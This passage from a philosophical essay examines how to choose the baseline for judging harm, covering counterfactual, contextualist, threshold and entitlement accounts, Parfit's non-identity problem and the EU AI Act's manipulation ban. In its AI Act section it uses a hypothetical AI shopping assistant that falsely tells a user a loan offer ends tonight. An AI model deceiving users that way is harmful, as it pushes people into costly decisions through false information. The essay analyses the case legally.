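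There are also legitimate ways to pass the reversal test. Few people doubt that the metric system is superior, but switching might cost the United States more than it would gain. Making everyone four inches taller would mean adapting clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. Ana's orchard is also a transition cost. Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily exaggerate these costs, which arise once, while the benefits of a change may be permanent. They also accept risk as a reason, but only if the expected losses from a change are greater than the expected gains. Sometimes the present value is better than those on either side of it. If the farmers have 4 units each, moving water in either direction makes them less equal, so someone who values equality has a reason to oppose both changes.

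Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test needs modifying, that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they believed. Bostrom and Ord themselves expect the test to give a less definite answer when the proposed change is very large.

Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with transition costs and risk. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and most people would agree to use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. But then it is hard to explain why using the therapy would have been bad if there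 had never been any poison, since people would have ended up with the same intelligence.

The example works by switching between two meanings of "status quo". At first it means the present level of intelligence, which people must use the therapy to preserve. Later it means whatever will happen if nobody intervenes, which people preserve by leaving the recovery alone. Baselines for harm have the same ambiguity. Vera's status quo could be the 60 she had in January or the 30 she would reach by December without treatment. At 45, she is below the first baseline and above the second.

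## What would have happened otherwise as baseline

The counterfactual comparative account compares how Vera fared with how she would have fared without treatment. Her baseline is therefore 30, even though the year it describes never took place. On this account, her doctor benefited her, and the rival who tampered with Tom's cast harmed him.

Medical researchers already reason this way. As Immerman points out, they judge a drug by comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't, rather than the same patients before and after taking it. Comparing the two groups holds the disease constant and isolates the drug's effect. But whoever designs the trial has to decide whether the second group gets nothing, a placebo or the usual treatment. The counterfactual comparative account leaves the same decision open, because "had it not occurred" doesn't specify what happens instead.

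### Three ways of not doing something

Omar has pneumonia. Dr Hale gives him an outdated antibiotic, and a month later his well-being is 45. The table shows three things she might have done instead. The case and its figures are invented.

| What Dr Hale does instead | Omar's level | Verdict on the drug she gave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | Benefit of 25 |
| The next most likely thing for her, which is to give another outdated drug from the same shelf | 45 | Neither |
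| What a normal doctor would do, which is to give the current drug | 80 | Harm of 35 |

The first baseline depends only on how the disease develops. The second also depends on Dr Hale's habits. Her prescription counts as a benefit if she would otherwise have sent Omar home with vitamins, and as a harm if she would otherwise have called a specialist, even though Omar and the drug are the same in both cases. The third depends on what "normal" means. If it means statistically normal, and most doctors in the region still use the outdated drug, Omar's baseline is 45. If it means competent, his baseline is 80, but that depends on a standard of what doctors owe their patients.

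Philosophers usually choose something like the second reading. They imagine the closest possible world, the one most like ours except that the action doesn't occur, and see how the person fares there. *Harming In Context* (Norcross 2005) introduced a well-known counterexample. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach notorious for his temper, chokes someone who has irritated him. He has been taking anger-management classes, and if he hadn't choked his victim, he would have done something much worse. The victim is therefore worse off in the closest world without the choking, so the choking counts as a benefit.

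Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the counterfactual comparative account in general but accepts that this example defeats the closest-world reading. He adds that the more malevolent people are, the more likely their bad acts are to count as benefits on this reading. Conversely, kind people's good acts can count as harms. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg describe a man who gives a friend very good golf clubs but would otherwise have given him better ones.

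### Alice, Eve and the distracted driver

Other people's expected behaviour can lower a victim's baseline, just as Knight's own character does. Suppose Alice robs Bob of $500 a moment before Eve, who was waiting around the corner, would have taken it. Bob would have lost the money anyway, so on the counterfactual comparative account Alice did him no harm. Switching to a no-action baseline doesn't help, because Eve would still have robbed Bob if Alice had done nothing. Eve didn't harm him either, since she never did anything to him. If Eve would also have broken Bob's arm, the account implies that Alice benefited him by robbing him first.

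If Alice robs Bob when Eve would otherwise have robbed him, Bob's baseline is how well off he would have been after Eve's robbery. Eve's intended crime therefore becomes part of the standard for judging Alice, and fewer robberies count as harm when there are more robbers on the street. A factory's owners could likewise argue that their waste harmed nobody downstream because another factory was about to pollute the river just as badly.

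The baseline also includes the good that other people are expected to do. In an example from Johansson and Risberg, a hundred admirers queue to cure Batman of a disease. The first gives him a pill that works, but the second would have given him an equally good one. Batman is no better off than he would have been without the first admirer, so on this baseline the first admirer gets no credit for curing him.

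One reply is to hold fixed the fact that Eve didn't rob Bob. In the baseline, Alice leaves Bob alone and Eve still doesn't rob him, so he keeps his $500, and Alice has harmed him. But someone has to decide which facts to hold fixed. In a case of Immerman's, a distracted driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and a bystander pushes her out of the way, skinning her knee. If we hold fixed the fact that the driver didn't hit her, she crosses the road uninjured in the baseline, and the bystander harmed her. This reply therefore needs a reason to leave Eve out of the baseline and keep the driver in. A rule that left out all wrongdoing would leave out the driver too, because driving while distracted is wrong.

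Another reply appeals to actual causation: Alice's robbery caused the loss, and Eve's plan had no effect. Johansson and Risberg state this view generally as the claim that an event harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state. They list several meanings of "bad state". It can be a state that is bad in itself, but being $500 poorer isn't. It can be a state worse than the person's earlier one, as in Zhou's definition, which covers Bob's loss but not Tom's blocked recovery. Or it can be a state without which the person would be better off, which reintroduces a counterfactual.

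Causation doesn't distinguish Alice from the rescuer either, since the rescuer's push did cause the skinned knee. A defender can say that the skinned knee is a harm in one respect and that the push prevented a far greater injury. That is surely right, but "the push prevented an injury" is a claim about what would have happened without it.

Johansson and Risberg propose that an event harms someone if it adversely affects their well-being. They don't analyse "adversely affects" because they think people understand it well enough to apply it. Their proposal gives a natural verdict on Alice, but an engineer can't use it to get a number for B.

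Alice seems to differ from the rescuer in that she had no right to the money. Suppose she takes only $100 and her presence scares Eve away, so Bob goes home with $400 he would otherwise have lost. Most people would still say Alice robbed him. If the robbery also harmed him overall, the baseline must be what Bob was entitled to keep.

### Letting the conversation choose

Norcross argues that there is no single correct comparison. In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), he proposes that an act harms a person if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been "had the appropriate alternative been performed". Which alternative is appropriate depends on the conversation people are having about the act. Eggleston reports that one important factor is salience, roughly how much the participants have a particular alternative in mind.

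In Norcross's example, his father writes a will that leaves him half the estate. Without a will, Norcross would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. If people are discussing his plans to invest the whole estate, they can truly say the will harmed him. If they are discussing how he treated his father, they can truly say it benefited him. In both conversations, he gets less than the whole estate and more than nothing. Norcross holds that only comparisons like these are fundamental moral facts, and that "this act harmed that person" is not one.

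On this view, known as contextualism, inspectors reviewing Dr Hale's prescriptions could correctly say that she harmed Omar, because they have the current drug in mind. Aid workers who are used to places without doctors could correctly say that she helped him.

In a 2025 paper in *Utilitas*, part of an exchange about the book, Eggleston objects that contextualism would allow someone to say, "Yesterday I called that act a harming, and what I said was true, but it was not a harming," which sounds like a contradiction. It would also mean that a person who knew everything about an act and its effects might still not know whether an earlier claim of harm was true, because they hadn't heard the rest of the conversation. And every competent speaker knows that what "I" and "here" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, but people generally don't think "harm" works like that.

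In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) answers the first objection with a comparison to the word "here". Someone can truthfully say, "Yesterday, in another town, I said 'the act occurred here', but the act did not occur here." He also thinks that uncertainty about context would be rare. For example, if he pokes Eggleston in the eye with a sharp stick, almost any conversation about it will compare the poke with something that leaves Eggleston better off. As for speakers' ignorance, he points out that many people once thought the standards of politeness were universal, but it is now widely accepted that they vary. These replies show that "harm" could depend on context without most speakers noticing, but not that it does.

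### A hundred buttons

Eggleston and Norcross disagree most sharply about a machine with a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If nobody presses a button, a victim will suffer excruciating pain. Button 99 reduces the pain slightly, 98 reduces it slightly more, and so on down to 0, which prevents it entirely. A woman who has wandered in presses 99.

If she had done nothing, or had never been there, the victim would have suffered slightly more, so pressing 99 benefited him on either baseline. Norcross thinks she clearly harmed him. Eggleston accepts that she benefited him but says that only a monster would choose 99, and that an act can benefit someone and still deserve severe criticism.

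To support this verdict, Eggleston reverses the example. If nobody presses a button, Vincent will enjoy extreme pleasure. Button 99 reduces that pleasure slightly, lower-numbered buttons reduce it more, and button 0 eliminates it. Angela presses 99. She could have left him with no pleasure, but it is natural to say that she harmed him by taking away some of what he was about to have. This judgment uses the no-action baseline, and Eggleston sees no reason to abandon it when the machine produces pain. He also imagines extra buttons that would hurt the victim more than doing nothing would. If adding them turned pressing 99 from a harm into a benefit, he argues, contextualism would be too sensitive to which options are available.

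Norcross answers that however many worse buttons there are, people in almost every conversation would still compare pressing button 99 with pressing button 0, which is just as easy to press. He also argues that calling the act a benefit would make no moral difference, because once we know what every button does, we know how bad the choice was.

He then adds a second person, who would have pressed 0 but wanders off on seeing someone else at the controls. If the woman had been present and done nothing, the victim would have suffered the full agony. If she had never arrived, he wouldn't have suffered at all. Pressing 99 is therefore a benefit if "not done" means that she is present but inactive, and a harm if it means that she is absent. Eggleston defends both readings without choosing between them, and Norcross replies that at most one can be correct.

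Eggleston can call an act beneficial and still blame the agent because his moral theory can condemn the act on grounds other than harm. An AI system whose only rule was a prohibition on harm would have no such grounds, so a no-action baseline would permit it to press any of the hundred buttons, even the one that is its second-worst option.

### Naming the alternative

In the same exchange, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong presses Norcross to explain what makes an alternative appropriate, since reasonable people could disagree about that even within one conversation. His own view, contrastivism, is that we should name the alternative we are using and avoid calling any alternative the right one. A contrastivist would say that Dr Hale left Omar better off than no treatment would have and worse off than the current drug would have, but would suspend judgement on whether she harmed him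 apart from any comparison.

Norcross considers the two views close because both treat the fundamental moral facts as comparative. He compares disputes about the appropriate alternative to a dispute over whether LeBron James is tall for a professional basketball player. The speakers may have different minimum heights in mind, and we can understand each of them without deciding which height is correct. He slightly prefers his own word, "appropriate", because what people expect of one another often helps determine what they mean. The word makes it explicit that values can enter when people in a conversation choose a baseline.

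Contrastivism makes the choice of baseline most explicit. A doctor who adopted it could tell Omar how each treatment compares with the others and let him decide. But a harm prohibition has to permit or forbid the outdated drug, so whoever writes it has to choose which alternative to compare the drug with. Formal definitions call this alternative the default action.

### Two attempts at a principled choice

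Immerman tries to derive the right comparison from three requirements. A baseline should hold external factors constant, as a drug trial does with the disease. It should replace the act with something neutral, because choking someone looks good when compared with dismembering them. And it should allow for people sometimes being obliged to harm. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler does what they ought to do, but the dog is still worse off for being hit. This last requirement rules out comparing an act with the least that morality demands of the agent.

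Immerman concludes that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. On this "worse than nothing" account, Knight harmed his victim, who would have been fine if left alone. But "nothing" needs interpreting, since even breathing in a shared room slightly reduces the oxygen available to everyone else. Immerman considers two readings, "virtually nothing" and "nothing that harms or benefits", without choosing between them. The first requires a threshold below which effects don't count, and the second makes the definition of harm circular.

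The account also implies that neglect is not harm. An owner who lets a dog starve has failed to do something for it, which Immerman distinguishes from doing something to it. He accepts this implication, saying that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm. This also fits the common belief that drowning a child is worse than letting one drown. The distinction is reasonable in a moral theory that includes other duties, but, as with the buttons, a system that only had to avoid harm could let the dog starve. Alice does not harm Bob on this account either, because Eve would have robbed him if Alice had done nothing to him.

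Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, thinks the counterfactual comparative account is wrong to treat every description of an act as equally suitable for evaluation. In one example, Jill punches Jack, a rising film star, and ruins his career, but if she hadn't punched him she would have shot him dead. On the counterfactual comparative account, her act is a benefit if it is described as punching Jack, since he would otherwise have died, but a harm if it is described as attacking him, since he would otherwise have kept his career.

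He selects the description by asking whether the affected person's life is close enough to the best available to be worth wanting. The method has four steps:

1. List the outcomes that the agent's available acts could bring about.
2. Divide them into those in which the person's life is more like the best of them and those in which it is more like the worst.
3. Find the pair of alternative acts that corresponds to this division.
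4. An act harms the person if it is a way of doing the worse of the two, and benefits them if it is a way of doing the better.

Dr Hale could leave Omar at 20 by giving no antibiotic, at 45 by prescribing the outdated drug, or at 80 by prescribing the current one. If we judge similarity by these levels alone, 45 is closer to 20 than to 80, so the relevant comparison is between giving the current drug and not giving it. Prescribing the outdated drug is a way of not giving the current one, so it harms Omar. If the current drug could bring him only to 65, 45 would be closer to the best outcome. The relevant comparison would then be between giving some antibiotic and giving none, so prescribing the outdated drug would benefit him.

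Thieme's method doesn't depend on what Dr Hale would probably have done, which is an advantage over the closest-world reading. It requires a complete list of her options and a judgement, which Thieme admits is vague, of how similar two lives are. Eggleston's complaint about instability also applies to it. Suppose the victim's pain rises in equal steps from 0 at button 0 to 100 if nobody presses anything. The line between harm and benefit is at 50, so pressing button 52 harms him. If we add ten buttons that cause pain from 101 to 110, the line moves to 55 and pressing button 52 benefits him.

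The method gives results in Alice's case that few people would accept. If she can only rob Bob or walk past, he loses $500 either way, so the robbery is neutral. If she could also warn him, robbing him is a harm, but so is walking past, because she doesn't warn him in either case.

### "Otherwise" in the EU AI Act

Legality also depends on a counterfactual under Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. The article bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes them to take one "that they would not have otherwise taken". That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Applying the article therefore requires comparing the decision a person made with the one they would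 otherwise have made, before comparing levels of well-being.

Suppose an AI shopping assistant falsely tells Lena that a loan offer ends tonight, and she borrows €10,000 at a very high rate. If "otherwise" means without any AI, she took a decision that she would not otherwise have taken, because she would not have borrowed. The same is true if it means with a neutral adviser, who would have led her to a smaller loan from her bank. But if it means with ordinary advertising, its urgent slogans would have led her to the same €10,000 loan, so the ban doesn't apply.

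The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* use more than one baseline. For manipulative techniques, they refer to decisions that people would normally not have made without those techniques. This compares Lena's decision with the one she would have made using the same assistant without the trick. For deception, they refer to behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to the AI system or to the deceptive content it generated. If we remove the system, the comparison is with what people would have done without AI.

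The two comparisons can give different results. If an honest version of the assistant would have talked Lena into the same loan, removing only the false deadline leaves her decision unchanged, while removing the assistant changes it. The European Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm, which should keep the comparison without the assistant from covering honest advice. But Lena's case then raises the same problem as Alice's, because the false deadline may have caused a decision she would have made anyway.

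The guidelines use ordinary advertising as a limit on what counts as distortion. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion", and an AI system is likely to stay within that limit if it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent and complies with the relevant law. This is a standard for how a seller may behave, not a prediction of what Lena would have done after seeing an advertisement. The neutral adviser is closest to the article's phrase "informed decision", because to judge whether the assistant impaired Lena's ability to make one, we have to compare her with someone who has accurate information.

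Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly for that reason, the Commission says in its guidelines that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly, which a company can use to argue for whichever comparison leaves the decision unchanged. The guidelines aren't binding, as LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes, and the Court of Justice of the European Union gives the authoritative interpretation.

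A company might argue in court that a rival's equally deceptive assistant would have sold Lena the same loan. If "otherwise" means a world without this company's assistant, the baseline includes the rival's expected deception, just as it included Eve's robbery. If "otherwise" means a world in which nobody deceives Lena, the defence fails, but the court is then comparing her decision with one made under conditions she was entitled to.

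## Baselines set by what people need or are owed

Suppose Lena pays off her loan and still has a comfortable home and enough to eat. Measured against a minimum standard of living, the false deadline did not harm her. But if she had a right to honest information from the seller, the deadline left her worse off than she was entitled to be, and so harmed her on that baseline. By contrast, a farmer who goes hungry after a drought falls below any plausible minimum, yet he may still have everything he has a right to if nobody owed him food.

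Both baselines are normative, but a minimum is usually the same for everyone, regardless of how a person came to be above or below it. An entitlement depends on what a person owns, what others have promised them and what other rights they have.

### Harm as a bad state

The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman both hold that harm is a bad condition rather than a change for the worse. For Shiffrin, it is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, objects that mice can suffer harm although they probably have no will. He also imagines someone who breaks your arm while you are unconscious and restores it before you wake. A defender of Shiffrin could reply that you would have objected if you could. But breaking the arm of a man too depressed to want anything would also harm him, even though he would not object.

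Harman's account is broader, since it covers any bad state. Rabenberg considers developing a view like hers by listing the components of well-being, such as health, friendship and intelligence, and giving each an "acceptability threshold". A person suffers harm if they fall below any threshold. Someone with 90 for friendship and 30 for health would be harmed if both thresholds were 50, even though their scores average 60. The thresholds might also vary with a person's projects and stage of life. Anyone who sets such a baseline therefore has to choose both the components and a level for each.

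Shiffrin values one implication of these accounts, that a billionaire who accidentally loses $1,000 suffers no harm. She is troubled by the idea that redistributing undeserved wealth harms the rich merely because they end up with less. Rabenberg thinks that the billionaire does suffer a small harm, and that egalitarian systems harm people too, arguably with good reason. A rule that forbade all harm would therefore permit taxing the billionaire to pay for a school on Shiffrin's baseline but not on Rabenberg's view.

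### Conserving and depleting

Thresholds matter most for people who don't exist yet. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a choice between conserving natural resources and depleting them. Depletion would make life slightly better for people now and considerably worse for people a few centuries later.

However, the two policies would lead to different people being born. A policy on energy or land affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later grows from a different egg and sperm and, on Parfit's view of identity, is a different person. Smaller policies also have this effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than a million births. After a few centuries, perhaps nobody alive under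 depletion would have existed under conservation.

The figures below are illustrative. Under depletion, people now live at 75 and future people at 60. Under conservation, people now live at 72 and a different set of future people at 80.

| Baseline | Harmed by depletion | Harmed by conservation |
|---|---|---|
| What the same person would have had under the other policy | No one | Everyone alive now, by 3 |
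| Minimum of 70 | Everyone in the future, by 10 | No one |
| Minimum of 50 | No one | No one |

On the counterfactual baseline, depletion does not harm the future people who live at 60, because under conservation they would not have existed and different people would have lived at 80. A status quo baseline gives the same result, since nobody has a level of well-being before they exist. This is the non-identity problem. If the only rule were a ban on harm, measured against the counterfactual baseline, it would permit depletion and forbid conservation, because conservation leaves each person alive now 3 units worse off.

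The problem arises only for actions that affect who exists. Someone who sets a booby trap today can harm a person who would have been born anyway, as Meyer points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice*.

One can oppose depletion without claiming that it harms anyone. On an impersonal view, a future with lives at 80 is better than one with the same number of lives at 60, whoever lives them. This is a natural response to Parfit's case, but it relies on ranking futures by how good they are, which a rule that only forbids harm to particular people does not do.

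Meyer keeps the idea that someone must suffer the harm and changes the baseline to a threshold. On his account, an action harms a person only if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent causes or allows the person to be below the threshold, or to come into existence below it.
2. The person would not be in that state if the agent had not acted towards them at all.
3. If the agent cannot avoid causing such harm, the agent fails to keep it to a minimum.

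With a threshold of 70, depletion meets all three conditions. It brings people into existence at 60, they would not be at 60 if they did not exist, and the government could have avoided this by conserving. If the threshold were 85, future people would fall below it under either policy, by 25 under depletion and by 5 under conservation. A government that conserves is then excused under the third condition, since it has kept the shortfall as small as it could.

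One objection is that people at 60 have lives worth living and are presumably glad to be alive. If depletion violated a right of theirs, they would waive it rather than wish themselves out of existence. Meyer replies that a person can have a legitimate complaint about how others treated her without wishing they had acted differently. She is worse off than she ought to be, though she could never have been better off. Some philosophers would rather not redefine harm this way. Unruh (2024) reports that Axel Gosseries, who works on justice between generations, calls this approach the "new grammar strategy" and rejects it.

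### Where to put the threshold

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 means that depletion no longer counts as harming anyone, so a defender of thresholds needs a reason for choosing the figure. Critics such as the philosopher Richard Arneson argue that any priority threshold is arbitrary. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Meyer considers several ways to set the threshold.

One option is to set the baseline at the average level of a person's contemporaries. Under depletion everyone in the future lives at 60, so nobody falls below the average. Any level would pass this test as long as everyone was equally badly off. Another option is to use the level of the generation that makes the decision. Future people at 60 would then fall 15 short of the 75 that people now enjoy under depletion. But a generation that lived at 40 would owe its successors no more than 40, which might not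 be enough to live decently. The American political philosopher John Rawls argued instead that each generation must save what is necessary to establish and preserve just institutions, and that once they are secure it has no duty to make its successors richer.

Meyer favours a baseline of basic needs. Without food, people become apathetic, suffer organ damage and die, whatever their nationality, religion or social position. This partly answers the charge of arbitrariness, because nobody decided that human beings need food. The baseline works best near the bottom of the scale, because we cannot tell from the facts about hunger whether a minimally good life includes schooling, privacy or a secure job. Those could make the difference between 50 and 70. Many philosophers use an especially low threshold for the decision to have a child. On that threshold, causing someone to exist harms them only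 if, for instance, their life will be very short or painful. A government that adopted that threshold for resource policy would permit much more depletion than one that used basic needs.

Arneson and others also object that a threshold creates a sharp break where our moral convictions change gradually. This is true of a prohibition, which forbids an outcome of 69 and permits one of 71 if the line is at 70. It is less true of the amount of harm, which changes only slightly with a small move across the line. Under the formula max(0, B − U), a person at 69 suffers a harm of 1 and a person at 50 a harm of 20. A rule that weighed harms could therefore avoid the sharp break, though its results would still depend on where B is set.

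When not everyone can reach the threshold, using a minimum baseline also requires a value judgment about whom to help. Suppose the threshold is 70 and there is money either to raise Ida from 60 to 70 or to raise Jon from 20 to 45. Maximising the number of people at the threshold would mean helping Ida. Minimising the total shortfall would mean helping Jon, because that reduces the shortfall by 25 rather than 10. But if the money could instead raise Kim from 40 to 68, minimising the shortfall would mean helping Kim, because that reduces it by 28, even though Jon is worse off. Meyer thinks both rules will often sacrifice the worst off to people who are less badly off, and he prefers to give extra weight to those with least.

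### Losses above the threshold

If a thief steals a new convertible from a man who owns a mansion and a penthouse, the man remains far above any plausible minimum, so on a pure threshold account he suffers no harm. Meyer accepts that this is implausible. Rabenberg makes the same objection with the example of a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence. Average intelligence is not a bad state to be in, but she has surely lost something.

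Under a threshold baseline, harmless acts can also count as harmful. Suppose a doctor raises a patient from 10 units below the threshold to 5 below it. The patient is still in a bad state, but the doctor has obviously not harmed him. Harman answers that the doctor has prevented a worse state and has not caused a bad one. Rabenberg replies with a magician who gives a man a new arm to replace one he lost. The new arm hurts when he raises it, and it often goes numb. The magician did cause him to have a mediocre arm, so Harman's answer does not apply, yet it would be strange to call the gift a harm. Meyer's second condition deals with both cases, because both men would have been below the threshold even without help. But this condition depends on what would have happened otherwise, a comparison that thresholds seemed to make unnecessary.

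Meyer therefore considers a "disjunctive" notion of harm, on which an action can harm someone by meeting either the threshold conditions or the counterfactual one. The owner of the convertible counts as harmed because he would still have his car if the thief had not taken it, and future people count as harmed if depletion leaves them below the threshold. Meyer adds in his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this fits the law on compensation for injuries. A court that awards damages to a wealthy victim measures the loss from where the victim would have been without the injury, not from a minimum.

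Combining baselines has a drawback, which Meyer illustrates with two medical programmes that Parfit described. One tests pregnant women and treats the fetus for a rare condition. The other tests women before they conceive and advises carriers to wait at least two months and have a harmless treatment, so that a different child is born without the condition. Both programmes would prevent the same number of cases of the same handicap, but there is money for only one. Parfit thought it made no moral difference which was cancelled.

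If the handicap is severe enough to put children below the threshold, cancelling either programme harms them on the threshold baseline. Cancelling pregnancy testing also makes particular children worse off than they would have been, whereas the children affected by cancelling preconception testing would not have existed if it had gone ahead. On one reading of the disjunctive notion, there are two objections to cancelling pregnancy testing and only one to cancelling preconception testing. If the handicap were milder and the children stayed above the threshold, cancelling pregnancy testing would still harm them, but cancelling preconception testing would harm no one. Someone who agrees with Parfit that the two cancellations are equally bad would have to give up the counterfactual part of the notion, and with it the straightforward explanation of why the car thief did harm.

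Unruh's hybrid account instead combines a threshold with a status quo baseline, so that a person suffers harm if they have ill-being or if their well-being is lower than it was before. She replies to the complaint that this is just two theories joined by "or" by arguing that both kinds of harm adversely affect a person's actual welfare, whereas someone who merely fails to receive a benefit keeps the welfare they had. She also argues that Meyer's combination misses some harms. In her example, a careful lorry driver runs over a child who has jumped into the road, and the driver behind would otherwise have hit the child. The first driver could not have avoided the harm, and the child would have been no better off without him, so neither half of Meyer's disjunctive notion applies. On Unruh's account, the child suffered harm regardless of who did the harming.

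### The slave owner's proposal

A baseline of entitlement would deal with the stolen car more directly, since the owner has a right to it whether he is rich or poor. But what a person is entitled to can differ greatly from what was going to happen to them, as the American philosopher Robert Nozick showed in "Coercion" (1969).

Nozick wanted to distinguish threats from offers. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they refuse, so identifying one requires a baseline. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most later philosophers of coercion also focused on how a proposal changes the situation of the person who receives it. Often either what normally happens or what morality requires can serve as the baseline. A robber who says "your money or your life" departs from both, because people do not normally shoot strangers and are not allowed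 to.

In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner says he will not beat the slave tomorrow if and only if the slave does a certain task. Suppose, using invented figures, that the slave's day is worth 20 to him with a beating, 30 with the task and no beating, and 40 with neither. If the baseline is what the slave could expect, the proposal is an offer, because it gives him a chance to go from 20 to 30. But the owner morally ought, at the very least, not to beat him. Against that baseline of 40, the slave is 10 worse off if he accepts and 20 worse off if he refuses, so the proposal is a threat.

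The same ambiguity affects harm. If the baseline is what the slave could expect, the usual beating does not harm him. Words such as "expected" and "normal", which Dalrymple and colleagues use to describe their default utility, can hide this ambiguity.

Nozick tentatively suggested that when the normal and morally required courses of events diverge, the baseline is whichever one the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course. But suppose a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for $20 says he will now supply them only if the addict beats someone up. Morally, the dealer ought not to supply the drugs at all, but the addict prefers the normal course. On Nozick's suggestion, the proposal is therefore a threat, because it takes away a supply the addict was counting on.

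Others use the moral baseline alone. Writing about minimum wages, Sanchez describes an influential version on which a proposal is coercive if it would leave people worse off than if everyone acted as they morally ought to. As a baseline for harm, this is too broad because it assumes that the distracted driver was careful too, so the bystander's push would count as harming the pedestrian. To avoid this, we have to ask what the bystander owed her, and the bystander had no duty to leave her in front of a car.

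### Wrongful setbacks and the doctor next door

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg built rights into the definition of harm. He was looking for a sense of "harm" that legislators could use to decide what they may make criminal. He starts from interests, the things a person has a stake in. He writes that nature or bad luck can defeat an interest, but only human beings can "invade" one. An earthquake, for example, causes no harm in the usual legal sense, though it causes enormous harm in the ordinary sense.

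In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to interests, where "wrongful" means that it violates the victim's rights. He did not want the criminal law to treat it as harm when a baker ruins a competitor by opening a better shop across the street, or when a boxer breaks an opponent's nose in a fair fight. His definition excludes both cases, because the competitor has no right to his customers and the opponent consented. Likewise, the thief had no right to keep the stolen painting, so the court that makes her return it does not harm her in Feinberg's sense.

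The reason for narrowing harm in this way is political. If harm to others is a reason for the state to coerce people, a broad definition gives the state a reason to interfere in almost anything. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, use the term "scope problem" for the question of how to restrict the definition of harm enough to protect liberty without denying that real harms are harms.

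Feinberg relied on fifteen "mediating maxims", as Tahzib recounts, rather than deriving the relevant rights from a single theory of justice. For example, trivial setbacks and mere offence do not count as harm, and a normally harmless action does not become harmful because it upsets someone who is abnormally vulnerable. Each maxim adjusts the baseline. Under the maxim about vulnerability, a person with very sensitive hearing is entitled only to the quiet that an ordinary neighbour would need. Feinberg admitted that without such additions the harm principle is "a mere empty receptacle, awaiting the provision of normative content".

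Whether someone counts as harmed can depend on what they are owed, as a quarrel between neighbours shows. A London confectioner had been running noisy machinery in his kitchen for decades when a doctor moved in next door. Eight years later, the doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The noise and vibration disturbed his work, and in 1879 the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

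In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued that the problem is reciprocal, although it seems natural to say that the confectioner was harming the doctor and the court stopped him. Protecting the doctor harms the confectioner, who loses the use of his machinery. If both men have a right to use their premises as they like, no outcome gives each what he is owed. Coase thought the real question was which of them should be allowed to harm the other, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

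Suppose the machinery is worth £300 to the confectioner and the noise costs the doctor £200. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner can pay him £250 to put up with the noise, and both gain. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor will not pay the £300 or more it would take to stop him. Provided that bargaining costs nothing, the machinery runs either way, but the right determines whether the doctor ends the year £50 ahead or £200 behind. If harm is measured against what each man is entitled to, the right also determines who would need the other's permission, and so whose loss counts as harm.

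Coase's argument is strongest where the law could reasonably have gone either way. Stopping a mugger also leaves him worse off, but few people would see two competing claims there, because nearly everyone agrees about who should have the wallet. Unlike a prohibition, Coase's remedy requires adding up gains and losses on a common scale to choose the less serious harm, and it permits some harm to whoever loses less. Still, the symmetry between the neighbours makes it hard to derive entitlements from the facts of a case alone. The conflict required both men, and the volume of the noise does not determine whether the doctor had a right to silence. A court that protected the doctor because he was the one being harmed would have assumed that he had this right.

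### The circularity charge

Tahzib develops this worry into an objection to using harm to justify rights at all. Many liberals want to say that people have a right to freedom of conscience because their beliefs harm nobody. With a baseline of entitlement, the argument fails in the following way:

1. The right to freedom of conscience is supposed to follow from a ban on interfering with harmless conduct.
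2. To apply the ban, we have to know whether holding an unpopular belief is harmless.
3. On this baseline, someone's belief harms a neighbour only if it leaves the neighbour worse off than he has a right to be.
4. We therefore have to know whether the neighbour has a right to live among people who share his faith.
5. If people have a right to freedom of conscience, he has no such right, and if he has such a right, their freedom is limited. To settle step 4 is to settle what freedom of conscience people have.
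6. The ban on harm therefore cannot be what justifies the right, because nobody can apply the ban until the right is settled.

The philosopher David Brink said that harm, on such a reading, is the conclusion of an argument about interference and "not an independent premise". He rejected it as a reading of John Stuart Mill because Mill treated harm as a reason for interfering.

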